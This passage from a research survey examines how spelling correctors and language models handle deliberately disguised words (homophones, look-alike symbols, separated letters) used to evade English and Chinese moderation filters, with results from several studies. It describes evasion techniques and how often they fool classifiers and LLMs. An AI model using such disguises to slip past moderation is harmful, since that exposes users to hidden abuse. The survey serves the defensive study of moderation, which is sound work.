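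On a test set that mixed pinyin, abbreviated pinyin, split characters and ordinary look-alike or sound-alike errors, LIMIT reached a correction F1 of 81.2. The same model scored 75.2 with ordinary training and 75.6 with training on its own mistakes, so nearly all of the improvement on this test came from the similarity bonus. Feng and colleagues counted 33 over-corrections and 134 missed errors with LIMIT, compared with 124 and 522 with ordinary training.

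Better correction improved classification only slightly. On COLD, a dataset of offensive Chinese comments, a BERT classifier's accuracy fell from 93.1% on unaltered comments to 80.5% on altered ones. When LIMIT corrected the altered comments first, accuracy was 82.4%, recovering less than a sixth of the loss. The gains on four other Chinese tasks ranged from 0 to 3.5 percentage points.

Accuracy on unaltered text was exactly the same with and without LIMIT on all five tasks, possibly because Feng and colleagues ran LIMIT only on the altered text. Even a good corrector changes a few sentences, which would normally change a few answers. If LIMIT never processed the unaltered text, the identical scores are no evidence that it is harmless, and the 33 over-corrections are a better guide.

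### How well language models recover altered words

A separate corrector may be unnecessary if the language model that classifies a message can read altered words. Moffett and Dhingra (2025), in *Close or Cloze?*, tested this ability by asking models to name the original word from its altered form, without any context. They altered 7,911 English words with nine attack methods, which produced 325,724 different strings.

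The nine methods fall into three classes. Phonetic changes keep the sound, as in "fone" for "phone". Typo-like changes resemble typing mistakes, though one method adds, deletes and rearranges letters at random. Visual changes use look-alike characters, often from other scripts. Five people also recovered 500 words each. The table gives their accuracy in percent and how many percentage points above or below it each model scored. The models were given no examples beforehand, except for ByT5, a small model that Moffett and Dhingra trained for the task.

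| | Phonetic | Typo-like | Visual |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72.3 | 56.9 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4 | −2.9 | +9.3 | +11.3 |
| PaLM 2 | +1.2 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | −15.7 | −2.2 | −22.9 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | −8.1 | −6.9 | −30.4 |
| ByT5, trained on the same class | −6.4 | −11.5 | +15.7 |
| ByT5, trained on the other two classes | −26.2 | −25.7 | −40.9 |

GPT-4 did better than people on two of the three classes. The openly available models were close to people on typo-like changes but far behind on visual ones. Moffett and Dhingra point out that hidden preprocessing may explain part of this pattern, because OpenAI and Google could convert look-alike characters to ordinary letters before the text reaches the model. The human scores are also not an upper limit, because annotators could recognise a word but misspell it in their answer.

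The ByT5 results matter most for a platform that wants to correct every misspelling. After training on visual changes, this small model recovered visually altered words better than GPT-4. After training only on phonetic and typo-like changes, it recovered about 22% of the visually altered words. A corrector can therefore be excellent on the kinds of changes it was trained on and poor on new kinds, which evaders have every reason to invent.

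Context helps a model recover altered words, but it doesn't fully make up for failing to recognise them in isolation. Moffett and Dhingra altered one word in each of 5,000 research abstracts. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters recovered 91.9% of the visually altered words that it had also recognised in isolation, but only 49.6% of the others. An evader can also choose to alter words that are hard to guess from context. For example, many insults and compliments fit equally well in "he is a complete ___".

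They then asked models to judge whether social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic. Mistral's average AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.65 when half the words were visually altered. Correcting the comments with ByT5 beforehand raised it to 0.77, which recovered 80% of the loss. This is good evidence that restoring words can protect moderation models from such changes, at least when the corrector was trained on the same kind of change.

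These models date from 2023. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 newer open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. Their program, MulTypo, imitates typing errors on each language's keyboard. It simulates hitting neighbouring keys, swaps letters typed by different hands and chooses longer words more often. English readers judged an average of 10 out of 15 sentences with these typos to be natural, compared with about 5 out of 15 when the program did not take the keyboard layout into account.

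Zhao and colleagues measured how well models did their tasks, not whether they could identify the intended words. With one typo per ten words, the largest Gemma model lost 3.7% of its average score and the smallest lost 9.9%. Larger models were not consistently more robust, since the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%. Typos did the least harm on a task that asked whether one sentence follows from another, and the most on maths problems. Moderation is a classification task like the first, so typos may lower moderation scores less than maths scores, but Zhao and colleagues did not test it.

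Realistic typos hurt performance less than unrealistic ones. At the highest rate, seven typos per ten words, a Gemma model answered 61.9% of reading questions correctly with MulTypo's errors and 56.2% with errors generated without regard to keyboard layout. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models have already seen many human typos in their training text. If so, current models need a separate corrector more for unusual disguised spellings than for ordinary errors.

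The MulTypo study covers 12 languages but not Chinese. MulTypo alters the text on the screen, whereas a Chinese typist's slip passes through an input method before any text appears. For English, the maths experiment by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues also suggests caution, because correcting most of the misspelled words didn't significantly improve accuracy.

### The cost of over-correction

Correcting every unknown word can remove correctly spelled names, which often determine whether two sentences describe the same event. This happened in a test of whether two sentences have the same meaning, where the word recogniser that replaced unknown words with "a" lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89.0% to 84.0%. Keeping unknown words as typed left accuracy at 89.0% and also worked better against single edits (84.5% compared with 82.5%). The "a" fallback was slightly better only against two edits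 (82.5% compared with 81.5%). On these figures, in a mix of unaltered texts and texts with two edits, it would raise overall accuracy only if more than five in six texts had two edits.

Even a small loss of accuracy on unaltered text can outweigh a large gain on attacked text, because most text isn't attacked. The next table shows how common attacks would have to be before each defence raised overall accuracy, based on the film-review results for one edit of any kind.

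| Fallback for unknown words | Points lost on unaltered text | Points gained on attacked text | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the word | 0.5 | 22.2 | 2.2% of texts |
| Second recogniser | 1.0 | 27.2 | 3.5% of texts |
| Replace with "a" | 2.0 | 29.2 | 6.4% of texts |

If one text in 100 were attacked, all three would make the classifier slightly less accurate overall. A platform may still want one of them, because a missed threat can do more harm than a wrongly removed joke. The case for correction is also stronger than this calculation suggests, because it leaves out the benefit of repairing innocent typos. But a defence that does very well in a test where every text is attacked may not be worth using on ordinary traffic.

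Correctors are more likely to wrongly change slang and dialect than standard English because those words are less likely to be in their vocabulary. Gong and colleagues' corrector, for instance, hid an abusive message by changing the abbreviation "kys" to "keys". Correction can also make a harmless comment look abusive. A recogniser trained on film reviews would probably not know the Scots word "dinnae" ("don't"), and replacing it with "a" would turn "I dinnae hate them" into "I a hate them". With the negation gone, a classifier might well label the comment hateful.

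The average accuracy figures for these correctors can't show how often they change dialect speakers' innocent messages, or how often those changes alter the classifier's answer. Measuring both would require a test set of innocent messages in each dialect.

Correctors also make mistakes with offensive words. When Li and colleagues ran ordinary posts through Pycorrector before classifying them, accuracy in abuse detection fell by 4 points. They found that Pycorrector and a commercial corrector from Baidu had mistaken some toxic words for misspellings and changed them. A corrector trained mainly on polite text may have seen few insults and replace them with similar harmless words, which would hide abuse from the classifier even when nobody had tried to disguise it.

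Correcting only suspicious words reduces the damage. Moffett and Dhingra ran ByT5 only on words with characters outside ASCII, the basic set of unaccented Latin letters, digits and common symbols. Most of their visual attacks use such characters, which most English words lack. But the rule also sends "José" and "café" to the corrector and misses "idi0t" and "stupd", which are entirely ASCII. The rule would be useless in Chinese, where every character is outside ASCII.

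### Losing the evidence of a deliberate edit

Even perfect correction can remove useful information, because a disguised spelling can be a sign of intent. Many people write 微信 (WeChat) for harmless reasons, such as arranging to meet a friend, but someone who writes 薇信 is quite likely to be advertising. In an invented example, a platform receives 1,000 messages with 微信, of which 50 are advertisements, and 100 with 薇信, of which 90 are. A classifier given the original spelling can learn that 薇信 usually indicates an advertisement. After correction, all 1,100 messages contain 微信 and only about 13% are advertisements, so the classifier has to identify them from the rest of the text.

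Correcting every misspelling suits abuse detection better than spam detection, because "idiot" is usually insulting whether or not the writer disguised it. In both cases, a moderator who sees only the corrected message can't tell whether the writer tried to evade the filter.

A recogniser with low sensitivity is a strong defence because it gives the same output for many different spellings, but for the same reason its output can't show which spelling the writer chose. TextShield's sound vectors, for example, are designed to give 色 and 涩 the same representation.

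Correcting every misspelling erases evidence of deliberate disguise unless the platform also stores the original message. Comparing the two versions gives a list of changed words, but it mixes disguised words with typos, and with names and dialect words that the corrector should have left alone.

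## Deliberate misspellings collected from English-language platforms

Correcting a disguised spelling removes the evidence it contains, so it matters how good that evidence is. Researchers need words that people really altered to assess this, because attack programs are a poor guide to what evaders type. Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) note in *TaeBench* that these programs often produce toxic examples that are invalid or ambiguous. Other groups have therefore collected altered words from news comments, Reddit, Twitter and Facebook.

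### Finding altered words by their sound

*Perturbations in the Wild* presents ANTHRO, a method that looks for spellings that sound like a known word and differ from it by only a few letters. It builds on Soundex, an old system for indexing surnames. Soundex keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the other consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. ANTHRO also treats symbols such as "0", "1" and "@" as the letters they resemble, and it can keep the first two letters instead of one. Keeping two gives "bird" and "board" the separate codes BI630 and BO630, whereas Soundex gives both B630.

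Two spellings match if they have the same code and their edit distance is within a chosen limit. "Dirty" and "dirrrty" both become DI630, because a run of r's counts as one 6, the t becomes 3 and the final 0 is filler. They are two insertions apart, so they match only if the limit is at least 2.

The researchers applied this method to 18.3 million texts from nine collections, which they chose because offensive texts seemed likely to contain altered words. Hateful comments from news sites made up 12.7 million of the texts, and the rest came mainly from Wikipedia, Reddit, Twitter and a search engine. ANTHRO extracted more than 600,000 spellings, counting different capitalizations separately. These include altered spellings of ordinary words, such as "sht" for "shot". But "sht" is equally close to "shut" and a common swear word, and all of them share a code, so the method can't identify which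 word the writer meant.

*CRYPTEXT* (Le, Ye and colleagues, 2023) turned the method into a searchable database that keeps adding new spellings from Reddit and Twitter. It holds more than 2 million spellings, including correct ones, under about 400,000 sound codes. Moffett and Dhingra used ANTHRO in their word-recovery tests. The sound codes were designed for English, so the method would miss the homophone substitutions that Chinese users write.

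### What people write and what programs generate

People often alter a word to add a meaning, as in "democRATs" and "repubLIEcans". They also hyphenate words ("de-pres-sion"), repeat letters ("diiirty"), replace letters with emoticons, and add letters that don't change the pronunciation. Attack programs follow fixed rules. TextBugger may swap two letters, turning "garbage" into "gabrage", while VIPER adds accents to letters.

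*Perturbations in the Wild* checked how realistic the generated spellings are by looking for them in real comments. The Reddit test used five common swear words and counted a variant only if at least 50 different people had written it. The news test used more than 3,000 offensive words and 34 million comments.

| Source of the variants | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 266 of 323 (82.4%) | 55.7% |
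| TextBugger | 126 of 244 (51.6%) | 7.1% |
| VIPER | 1 of 31 (3.2%) | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | 0 of 31 (0%) | 0.27% |

ANTHRO had an advantage because it copies spellings from texts people wrote, most of them news comments. Even so, over 40% of its variants did not appear in the 34 million comments, so many of the spellings it collects must be rare, whether they are jokes, disguises or slips.

The researchers also showed people pairs of altered sentences, one by ANTHRO and one by TextBugger, and asked which kept the original meaning better and which a human was more likely to have written. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference and higher scores favour ANTHRO, online workers gave 0.82 for meaning and 0.71 for human authorship, while professional annotators gave 0.75 and 0.70.

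These judgements concern whether a person or a program wrote the text, not whether the person meant to misspell it. One reason participants gave for choosing ANTHRO's sentences was that they contained what looked like genuine typos. They found "stuupid" more convincing than TextBugger's "sutpid", although hurried typists often swap neighbouring letters. Some relied on what they had seen on Reddit or YouTube, or searched Reddit to see how common a spelling was.

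Misspellings written by people are also harder to undo. Converting accents and look-alike symbols to plain letters cut the success rate of VIPER and DeepWordBug to 17% or less in every test. With a spelling corrector added, TextBugger still succeeded in 66.3% of attacks on average and ANTHRO in 73.7%.

### NoisyHate and its effect on moderation models

*NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2025) presents a test set for toxic-speech detectors, built from altered words that people had written online. The researchers had other people check the samples and dropped the poor ones. They report that these alterations have different characteristics from those in generated datasets.

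Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) report in *ContiGuard* that the best detector in the original tests scored only 67.2. Their own detector combines a BERT classifier with a language model that tries to infer what an altered text means, and it learns new kinds of alteration one after another. They trained it on generated alterations. It averaged 86.5% accuracy on their generated test set and did better on NoisyHate, so its accuracy on NoisyHate was probably at least about 86.5%.

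Training on 20% to 60% of the generated data gave better results on NoisyHate than training on all of it. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the milder alterations in NoisyHate. A detector that overfits to extreme generated alterations may be less suited to what people write.

In the tests on generated text, missing letters, which could easily be ordinary typing errors, lowered accuracy more than inserted symbols did. Perspective, Google's toxicity service, correctly classified 77.2% of comments with inserted symbols, as in "i#dio!t", but only 60.5% of those with missing letters, as in "idot". For OpenAI's moderation service, the figures were 66.2% and 56.5%.

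### Ten kinds of alteration on Facebook

In *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, researchers at New York University and Facebook studied "engagement bait", posts that beg readers for likes, comments or shares. They sorted the alterations they found there and in earlier research into ten types. They call all ten adversarial but include unintentional alterations, which this report counts as ordinary spelling errors. The last column below is this report's assessment based on how people type, not a result from the paper.

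| Type | Example | Can a slip produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring key | "lime" for "like" | Easily |
| Swapped letters | "sahre" | Easily |
| Repeated or missing vowels | "likee" | Easily |
| Random spaces | "lik e" | Yes, if there is only one |
| Random punctuation | "lik,e" | Yes, if there is only one |
| Accented or look-alike letters | "lîke" | Seldom |
| Spaces between all letters | "l i k e" | Almost never |
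| Symbols between all letters | "l.i.k.e" | Almost never |
| Invisible characters between all letters | looks like "like" | Almost never |
| Several characters forming one letter | "SH/\RE" | Almost never |

One stray key press is enough to produce "Lik,e", but "L.i.k.e" needs a full stop after each of the first three letters. Even if a careless typist added a stray full stop after one letter in 100, all three would appear in the word only once in a million attempts (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01).

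The types of misspelling that people easily make by accident are also common in practice. The researchers note that neighbouring-key substitutions, swapped letters and changed vowels occur more often in ordinary posts than random spaces. A detector that looked only for the last few types in the table would rarely flag an accidental error, but it would miss every evader who only left out a vowel.

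Those last types are also the easiest to undo. The researchers wrote one rule that removes spaces or symbols repeated between letters, and another that converts look-alike characters to plain letters. They then altered every word longer than two letters in a test set, choosing one of the ten types at random. Their best classifier, which used FastText word vectors, had an AUROC of 0.790 on the original posts. On the altered posts, it scored 0.635 without the rules and 0.751 with them. The rules thus recovered about three quarters of the loss, and they did not lower the score on the original posts, which was 0.792 with the rules. The gain would probably be smaller on real posts, where changes that resemble slips are more common than in this test.

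### Repetition of one variant by many users

If thousands of people write the same odd spelling, they may well have learned it from each other. ANTHRO's results seem to support this, since Reddit users had written an average of 53 of its variants for each of the five swear words. But TextBugger generates its edits by imitating typos, and more than half of its variants also passed the 50-user test.

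On a large enough platform, slips also repeat. Suppose users have typed a swear word 50 million times and make one particular slip once in every 100,000 attempts. That produces 500 identical typos, probably from well over 50 people. If the same variant appeared 20,000 times, slips would explain only about 500 of them. A useful measure therefore compares how often a variant occurs, relative to the correct spelling, with how often the same kind of slip occurs in ordinary words.

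A high rate can also occur because many people don't know the correct spelling, as with "definately", or because a harmless form such as "pls" is popular. Once a spelling becomes slang, its origin can become irrelevant. "OK" began as a joke misspelling of "all correct" in the 1830s, and "pwn", gamers' slang for defeating someone, probably began as a typo for "own". "Pr0n" is harder to classify because some people used it to get past filters and others adopted it as a joke, and counting users can't separate the two groups.

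Quotation also makes user counts misleading. If one person posts "idi0t" as an insult and 500 others quote the post to condemn it, 501 people have used the variant, but only one was trying to evade moderation. A platform could exclude quoted and copied text from the count, but people also retype insults from memory.

Repetition is least useful for detecting some of the most obviously deliberate edits. *The Lies Characters Tell* (Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu, 2025) reports that people widely use look-alike Unicode characters to mask offensive content, yet almost none of the look-alike variants from VIPER and DeepWordBug turned up in real comments. Both findings can be true because a word can have so many look-alike spellings. If each of the five letters in "idiot" had ten look-alikes, the word could be written in about 161,000 ways (11⁵), so two evaders would seldom choose the same one. A detector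 should convert look-alikes to plain letters before counting, and record the conversion.

Changes in how often a misspelling appears may help show whether it is accidental or meant to evade a filter. Le and colleagues built a tool that tracks how often people on Reddit use each variant. An accidental misspelling should keep a fairly steady share of a word's uses, while an evasive one may spread soon after a platform starts blocking the word. A new joke spelling can spread just as fast, so the timing is most informative if the platform knows when its filter changed.

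### Concentration on sensitive words

People trying to evade a filter misspell the words it might block, so those words should be misspelled unusually often. Suppose people misspell "idiot" in 3% of its uses and neutral words of similar length in 0.5%. Ordinary slips would then explain about one sixth of the misspellings of "idiot", and the rest would probably have a cause specific to that word.

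A deliberate misspelling need not be an attempt to evade a filter. Many writers mask swear words out of politeness, and *Perturbations in the Wild* itself prints asterisks in the five swear words it tested. Political nicknames such as "democRATs" are also deliberate, but few filters would block the word "democrats", so writers have little reason to disguise it.

Such spellings are associated with negative opinions. Le and colleagues searched Twitter for posts from November 2021 and found that 67% of the results for "democrats" were negative. When they added altered spellings to the search, the share rose to 87%. For "vaccine", it rose from 46% to 61%. These results may not reflect all posts on Twitter, because even if every post with an altered spelling were negative, such posts would have to make up about 60% of the results to raise the "democrats" share that much. The search may have returned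 a limited number of posts for each spelling. A negative opinion about a party or a vaccine is also not abuse or evidence of evasion.

A sensitive word doesn't prove harm, even when the writer wants to avoid a filter. Surge AI, a company that sells labelled data, ran Perspective on real examples of non-toxic profanity, such as enthusiastic praise, and 61% received a toxicity score above 0.9. Users whose friendly messages disappear for this reason may start respelling their swear words. *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation* warns that some groups also disguise their words to protect themselves from surveillance or repressive governments.

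Altered spellings in quoted abuse are concentrated on sensitive words because someone who reports "he called me an idi0t" repeats both the insult and its disguised spelling. Standard slang can show the same pattern, since "wtf" abbreviates a swear word but most people type it without thinking about filters. A concentration of altered spellings on sensitive words is therefore better evidence about a group of messages than about a single message.

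### Symbols far from the intended key

The zero in "idi0t" can be a slip because its key is next to the o, but the 1 in "suic1de" is much stronger evidence of a deliberate misspelling. On a standard American keyboard, the 1 is at the far left and the i is on the right. "Republic@@ns" is even stronger evidence, because the @ requires the Shift key and the writer typed it twice.

Using this signal well requires information about the writer's keyboard. French keyboards have a separate key for é, and many phones put digits on a separate screen, so even a zero typed for an o is unlikely to be a slip there. Phones may also offer accented letters when a user holds down a key, so "lîke" can result from holding the i too long.

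When a substituted character is far from the intended key, a typing slip is unlikely, but the writer may still have had a harmless reason. Many people have for years written "gr8" in text messages, using the 8 for its sound. The singer Kesha long wrote her name "Ke$ha". Someone who copies an abusive message to report it also copies its symbols.

Software can also insert characters that nobody chose, including invisible ones. The Facebook researchers give Unicode character 200C as their example of an invisible separator, but Persian writers need it for correct spelling. The character is highly suspicious when it appears between all the letters of an English insult, but it may be ordinary elsewhere.

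### Accidental typos in the collections

ANTHRO checks how a word sounds and how far it is from a known spelling, but not whether the misspelling was deliberate, so it would keep many accidental errors. "Definately" and "definitely" have the same sound code, DE1534, and differ by one letter, so ANTHRO would store "definately" as a variant. It would also store "stupd" for "stupid", and "doctro" for "doctor" if the distance limit were 2 or more. The sound test would exclude some errors, such as "idipt" for "idiot", because the extra consonant changes the code.

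The number of accidental typos could be large. If the 18.3 million texts averaged 20 words and one word in 200 contained a typo, they would contain about 1.8 million typos. Many would be repeats, and the sound test would exclude others, but typos could still make up a substantial part of a list of 600,000 spellings. Choosing offensive texts doesn't solve this, since people also make typos when writing insults.

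NoisyHate's human checks should remove wrong matches such as "sht" for "shot" when the sentence makes the intended word clear. They are much less effective at removing accidental typos, because a reader can recognise an altered insult without knowing whether the writer altered it on purpose.

Accidental typos do little harm in training data for a toxicity classifier, but they matter if a developer labels every collected spelling "deliberate" and trains a detector of adversarial edits on those labels. The detector would learn to flag ordinary typos as deliberate evasion, and those mistakes would count as correct on a test set collected the same way.

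Removing every misspelling that could be accidental would make the labels cleaner, but it would also remove each "stupd" that someone typed to get past a filter. The remaining examples would be mostly look-alike symbols and separated letters, which simple rules already handle well. A better test set would keep the ambiguous spellings and label them as uncertain, unless the writer's other messages or the platform's records show whether the misspelling was deliberate.

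## Homophone substitutions in Chinese insults

A Chinese writer can hide an insult by typing its pinyin and choosing another character with the same sound. Careless typists make the same substitution by accident, so the matching sound is almost no evidence of intent. In English, by contrast, a symbol far from the intended key or a full stop between all the letters can indicate a deliberate disguise.

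The disguised insult can also be a real word. Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *ToxiCloakCN*, give the example of 肽键 (tàijiàn, "peptide bond") for 太贱 (tài jiàn, "so despicable"). A filter that searches for blacklisted words won't find it, and *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) lists homophones among the changes that such filters miss. A detector has to use the rest of the comment to tell whether 肽键 refers to the chemical bond or stands for the insult.

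### Real comments from RedNote

In most Chinese test sets, a program generated the disguises. For *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) instead collected comments from RedNote (Xiaohongshu), a Chinese social media platform. Their dataset, PCR-ToxiCN, has 500 comments, half of them offensive. In each comment, the writer replaced part of the text with something that sounds similar. The table shows the four kinds of replacement and how well Qwen2.5-72B, an open Chinese language model, identified the offensive comments of each kind.

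| Replacement | Offensive example | Harmless example | Offensive / harmless comments | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 沸物 ("boiling stuff") for 废物 (fèiwù, "worthless trash") | 李姐 ("Sister Li") for 理解 (lǐjiě, "understand") | 169 / 183 | 0.574 |
| Letters | SB for 傻逼 (shǎbī, "idiot") | "eye" for 爱 (ài, "love") | 50 / 37 | 0.891 |
| Digits | 3子 for 傻子 (shǎzi, "idiot"), as 3 is sān | 88 (bābā) for 拜拜 ("bye-bye") | 13 / 19 | 0.741 |
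| Mixed | 全价4万 ("full price 40,000") for 全家死完 ("whole family dead") | 1个鸡会 for 一个机会 ("a chance") | 18 / 11 | 0.875 |

Replacing characters with other characters is the most common form of substitution and the hardest for the model. The scores for digits and mixed forms are rough because each is based on only about 30 comments.

Three native speakers labelled each comment as offensive or not, and their agreement was high (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.815, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Guo and colleagues had already removed comments that were unclear without their context, which makes the test easier than real moderation. Nobody labelled why a writer had changed a word, but Guo and colleagues report that writers of offensive comments were often trying to get past moderation, while harmless replacements typically came from wordplay or typos.

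Several language models then classified each comment as offensive or not. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

| Model and method | Offensive comments missed (of 250) | Harmless comments flagged (of 250) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 141 | 6 | 0.597 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 157 | 6 | 0.533 |
| GPT-4o, with pinyin | 125 | 9 | 0.651 |
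| Qwen2.5-32B | 119 | 37 | 0.627 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning step by step | 149 | 20 | 0.545 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, with pinyin | 105 | 39 | 0.668 |
| o3-mini | 114 | 19 | 0.672 |

GPT-4o missed more than half of the offensive comments but wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the harmless ones. Every harmless comment in this test contains a respelling, so GPT-4o evidently did not treat a homophone as a sign of abuse. Its main problem was taking disguised comments literally.

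For example, one writer used 这大厦避风了 (zhè dàshà bìfēng le), "this building is sheltered from the wind", to mean 这大傻逼疯了 (zhè dà shǎbī fēng le), "this idiot has gone crazy". When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it analysed the sentence about the building, found no homophones with another meaning, and classified the comment as harmless. Guo and colleagues conclude that the extra steps made the models' explanations more orderly but didn't help the models recover the intended words. However, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, two models trained to reason before they answer, had the highest F1 scores without pinyin, so reasoning doesn't always hurt performance.

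A human reader might also be unsure whether the sentence about the building is sincere. It could be sincere under a photograph of a tower, but it almost certainly isn't under a video of someone shouting. A detector can't find a misspelling in the comment because every word is written correctly.

### Adding the pronunciation to the prompt

In the rows marked "with pinyin", a program transcribed each comment into pinyin without tones, and the model received both the comment and the transcription. The comment about the building becomes "zhe da sha bi feng le", in which the insult "sha bi" is as easy to see as "da sha" (building).

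Adding pinyin helped GPT-4o find 16 more offensive comments but also produced three more false alarms. This trade-off looks worse when offensive comments are rare. Suppose 10,000 comments contain sound-based respellings and 100 of them are offensive. Without pinyin, GPT-4o would flag about 281 comments, of which 16% would be offensive. With pinyin, it would flag about 406, of which 12% would be offensive. Three extra false alarms in 250 could easily be due to chance, so the true increase may be smaller or larger.

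A loss of precision would not be surprising, because leaving out the tones can make innocent and offensive words look the same. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, point out that 打人 (dǎrén, "hit someone") and 大人 (dàrén, "grown-up") both become "da ren".

Xiao and colleagues had earlier concluded that pinyin doesn't help. Their dataset, ToxiCloakCN, starts from 4,582 forum comments, about half of them offensive. A program replaced 30% of the characters in every comment, offensive or not, with homophones, and made a separate version with emojis. They report that adding pinyin to the text lowered every model's performance on the homophones, but their figures show this for three smaller open models and not for GPT-4o. With instructions in Chinese, adding pinyin raised GPT-4o's score on the homophone version from 0.727 to 0.741 and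 lowered its score on the original comments from 0.796 to 0.763.

The two studies' results are therefore more consistent than their conclusions. Adding pinyin helps a capable model with disguised comments but hurts it with ordinary ones. If these scores could simply be averaged, adding pinyin to every comment would be worthwhile only if more than about 70% of comments were disguised.

Guo and colleagues argue that programs make simple, predictable substitutions and that real users are more inventive. This is plausible, since writers in their dataset turn whole phrases into new sentences. However, the scores are weaker evidence for it than they appear. GPT-4o's 0.597 on PCR-ToxiCN is the F1 for offensive comments only, whereas Xiao and colleagues average the F1 scores for offensive and harmless comments. Averaged the same way, GPT-4o's score on PCR-ToxiCN is 0.683, not far below 0.727. The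 two studies also use different comments and prompts.

### Matching an insult by sound

A program can look for specific insults that a comment might be hiding, instead of asking a model whether the comment is offensive. *Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, C2TU, which restores disguised insults without training on disguised text. It concentrates on homophones, which TextShield's translator mostly failed to restore.

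C2TU starts with a graph of Chinese characters, in which a link means that two characters could replace each other by sound. Ma and colleagues link characters that share at least one pinyin pronunciation, ignoring tones. They also link every character to itself so that the method can find an insult in which the writer changed only one character.

They add links for five pairs of sounds often confused in regional speech: n and l, zh and z, ch and c, sh and s, and final ng and n. The last links 应 (yīng, "should") to 因 (yīn, "reason"), the pair that appeared among the Weibo errors.

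C2TU also needs a lexicon, here a list of insults in their ordinary spelling. It compares each word on the list, character by character, with every stretch of text of the same length. If every pair of characters is linked, the stretch is a candidate.

This step finds most disguises but also matches many harmless words. 干净 (gānjìng, "clean") matches 杠精 (gàngjīng), a word for a troll who argues about everything. Their second characters have the same pinyin without tones, and their first characters match only because of the dialect link between n and ng. 赶紧 (gǎnjǐn, "hurry") also matches 杠精, with the same link applied to both characters. One-character insults are worse, because every character with a similar sound becomes a candidate.

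### Comparing two versions of the sentence

C2TU then uses a language model to decide whether the typed word or the insult fits the sentence better. Let w be the typed word and l the insult it matches. P(w) and P(l) are the probabilities of each, given the text before and after it. The method calculates

ProbDiff = log P(w) − log P(l)

C2TU leaves the typed word alone when the value is positive, since that word is then more probable than the insult, and may restore the insult when the value is negative. Among the pairs with negative values, Ma and colleagues choose the one with the "largest difference", which is the most negative value in the formula.

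C2TU restores only that word and then recalculates the values for the remaining candidates, because a restored insult changes their context. It stops when no negative values are left. Ma and colleagues tried restoring all the candidates with negative values at once, but the results were less accurate.

The filter has two versions. The first hides the characters of the word one at a time, uses BERT to estimate each hidden character's probability from the text on both sides, and averages the logarithms of these probabilities.

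The second uses a larger language model that reads from left to right and so calculates the probability of a word only from the text before it. To include the text after it, Ma and colleagues compare whole sentences. Call the typed sentence X and the sentence with the insult restored X′. By the definition of conditional probability, P(w) is P(X) divided by the probability of the surrounding text, and P(l) is P(X′) divided by the same number. That number cancels out when one is divided by the other, which leaves

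ProbDiff = log P(X) − log P(X′)

The left-to-right model can calculate both terms. When Ma and colleagues used only the text before the word, the results were much worse.

The next table uses invented probabilities and natural logarithms. The two sentences with 辣鸡 (làjī, "spicy chicken") are candidates because the word sounds like 垃圾 (lājī, "rubbish").

| Typed sentence | P(X) | P(X′) | ProbDiff | Result |
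|---|---|---|---|---|
| 房间很干净 ("The room is clean") | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁷ | 16.1 | Keep "clean" |
| 我点了辣鸡翅 ("I ordered spicy chicken wings") | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.9 | Keep "spicy chicken" |
| 这游戏真辣鸡 ("This game is so spicy chicken") | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹³ | −4.6 | Restore "rubbish" |

In the first sentence, putting in 杠精 would give "the room is very troll", which hardly anyone would write, so the context rules out the match.

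Ma and colleagues tested the filter on ToxiCloakCN and on comments from the COLD dataset, in which they had disguised words with the same substitution program. The table compares matching alone with the full method, using a left-to-right model with 7 billion parameters.

| Dataset and method | Disguised characters found | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiCloakCN, matching alone | 92.7% | 11.4% |
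| ToxiCloakCN, C2TU | 69.1% | 91.0% |
| COLD, matching alone | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| COLD, C2TU | 88.4% | 99.7% |

On ToxiCloakCN, matching alone wrongly flagged almost one in five characters. The filter removed 99% of these false matches but also rejected about a quarter of the disguised characters that matching had found. Matching did much better on COLD, probably because its word list had only 115 words, compared with 387 for ToxiCloakCN.

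Ma and colleagues tested C2TU on ToxiCloakCN comments in which only 2.6% of the characters were disguised. Xiao and colleagues had replaced 30% in the original comments, so those in the C2TU test were evidently much easier to read.

### Disguises that have become words

Ma and colleagues describe 辣鸡 as more frequent on social media than 垃圾, the word it disguises. The published list of Chinese insults they adopted contained many such disguises. They changed each one back into the original insult and removed the duplicates, so their list has 垃圾 but not 辣鸡.

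This keeps the list short, but it makes the method depend on the language model assigning 垃圾 a higher probability than 辣鸡. A model trained on thousands of complaints about "spicy chicken" games may not do so. If it gave 这游戏真辣鸡 a probability of 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻¹⁵, ProbDiff would be +2.3 and C2TU would leave the sentence unchanged. The filter may therefore work worst on the best-known substitutions. A platform could avoid this by keeping 辣鸡 on the list as an insult in its own right and using context only to distinguish the insult from the food.

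A popular homophone substitution is also weak evidence that the writer wants to evade a filter. Someone may write 辣鸡 because friends do, or because it sounds funnier and milder than 垃圾 ("rubbish"). It could even be a typing error, since an input method may well list a popular form such as 辣鸡 right after 垃圾, though it is unlikely to offer a rare non-word.

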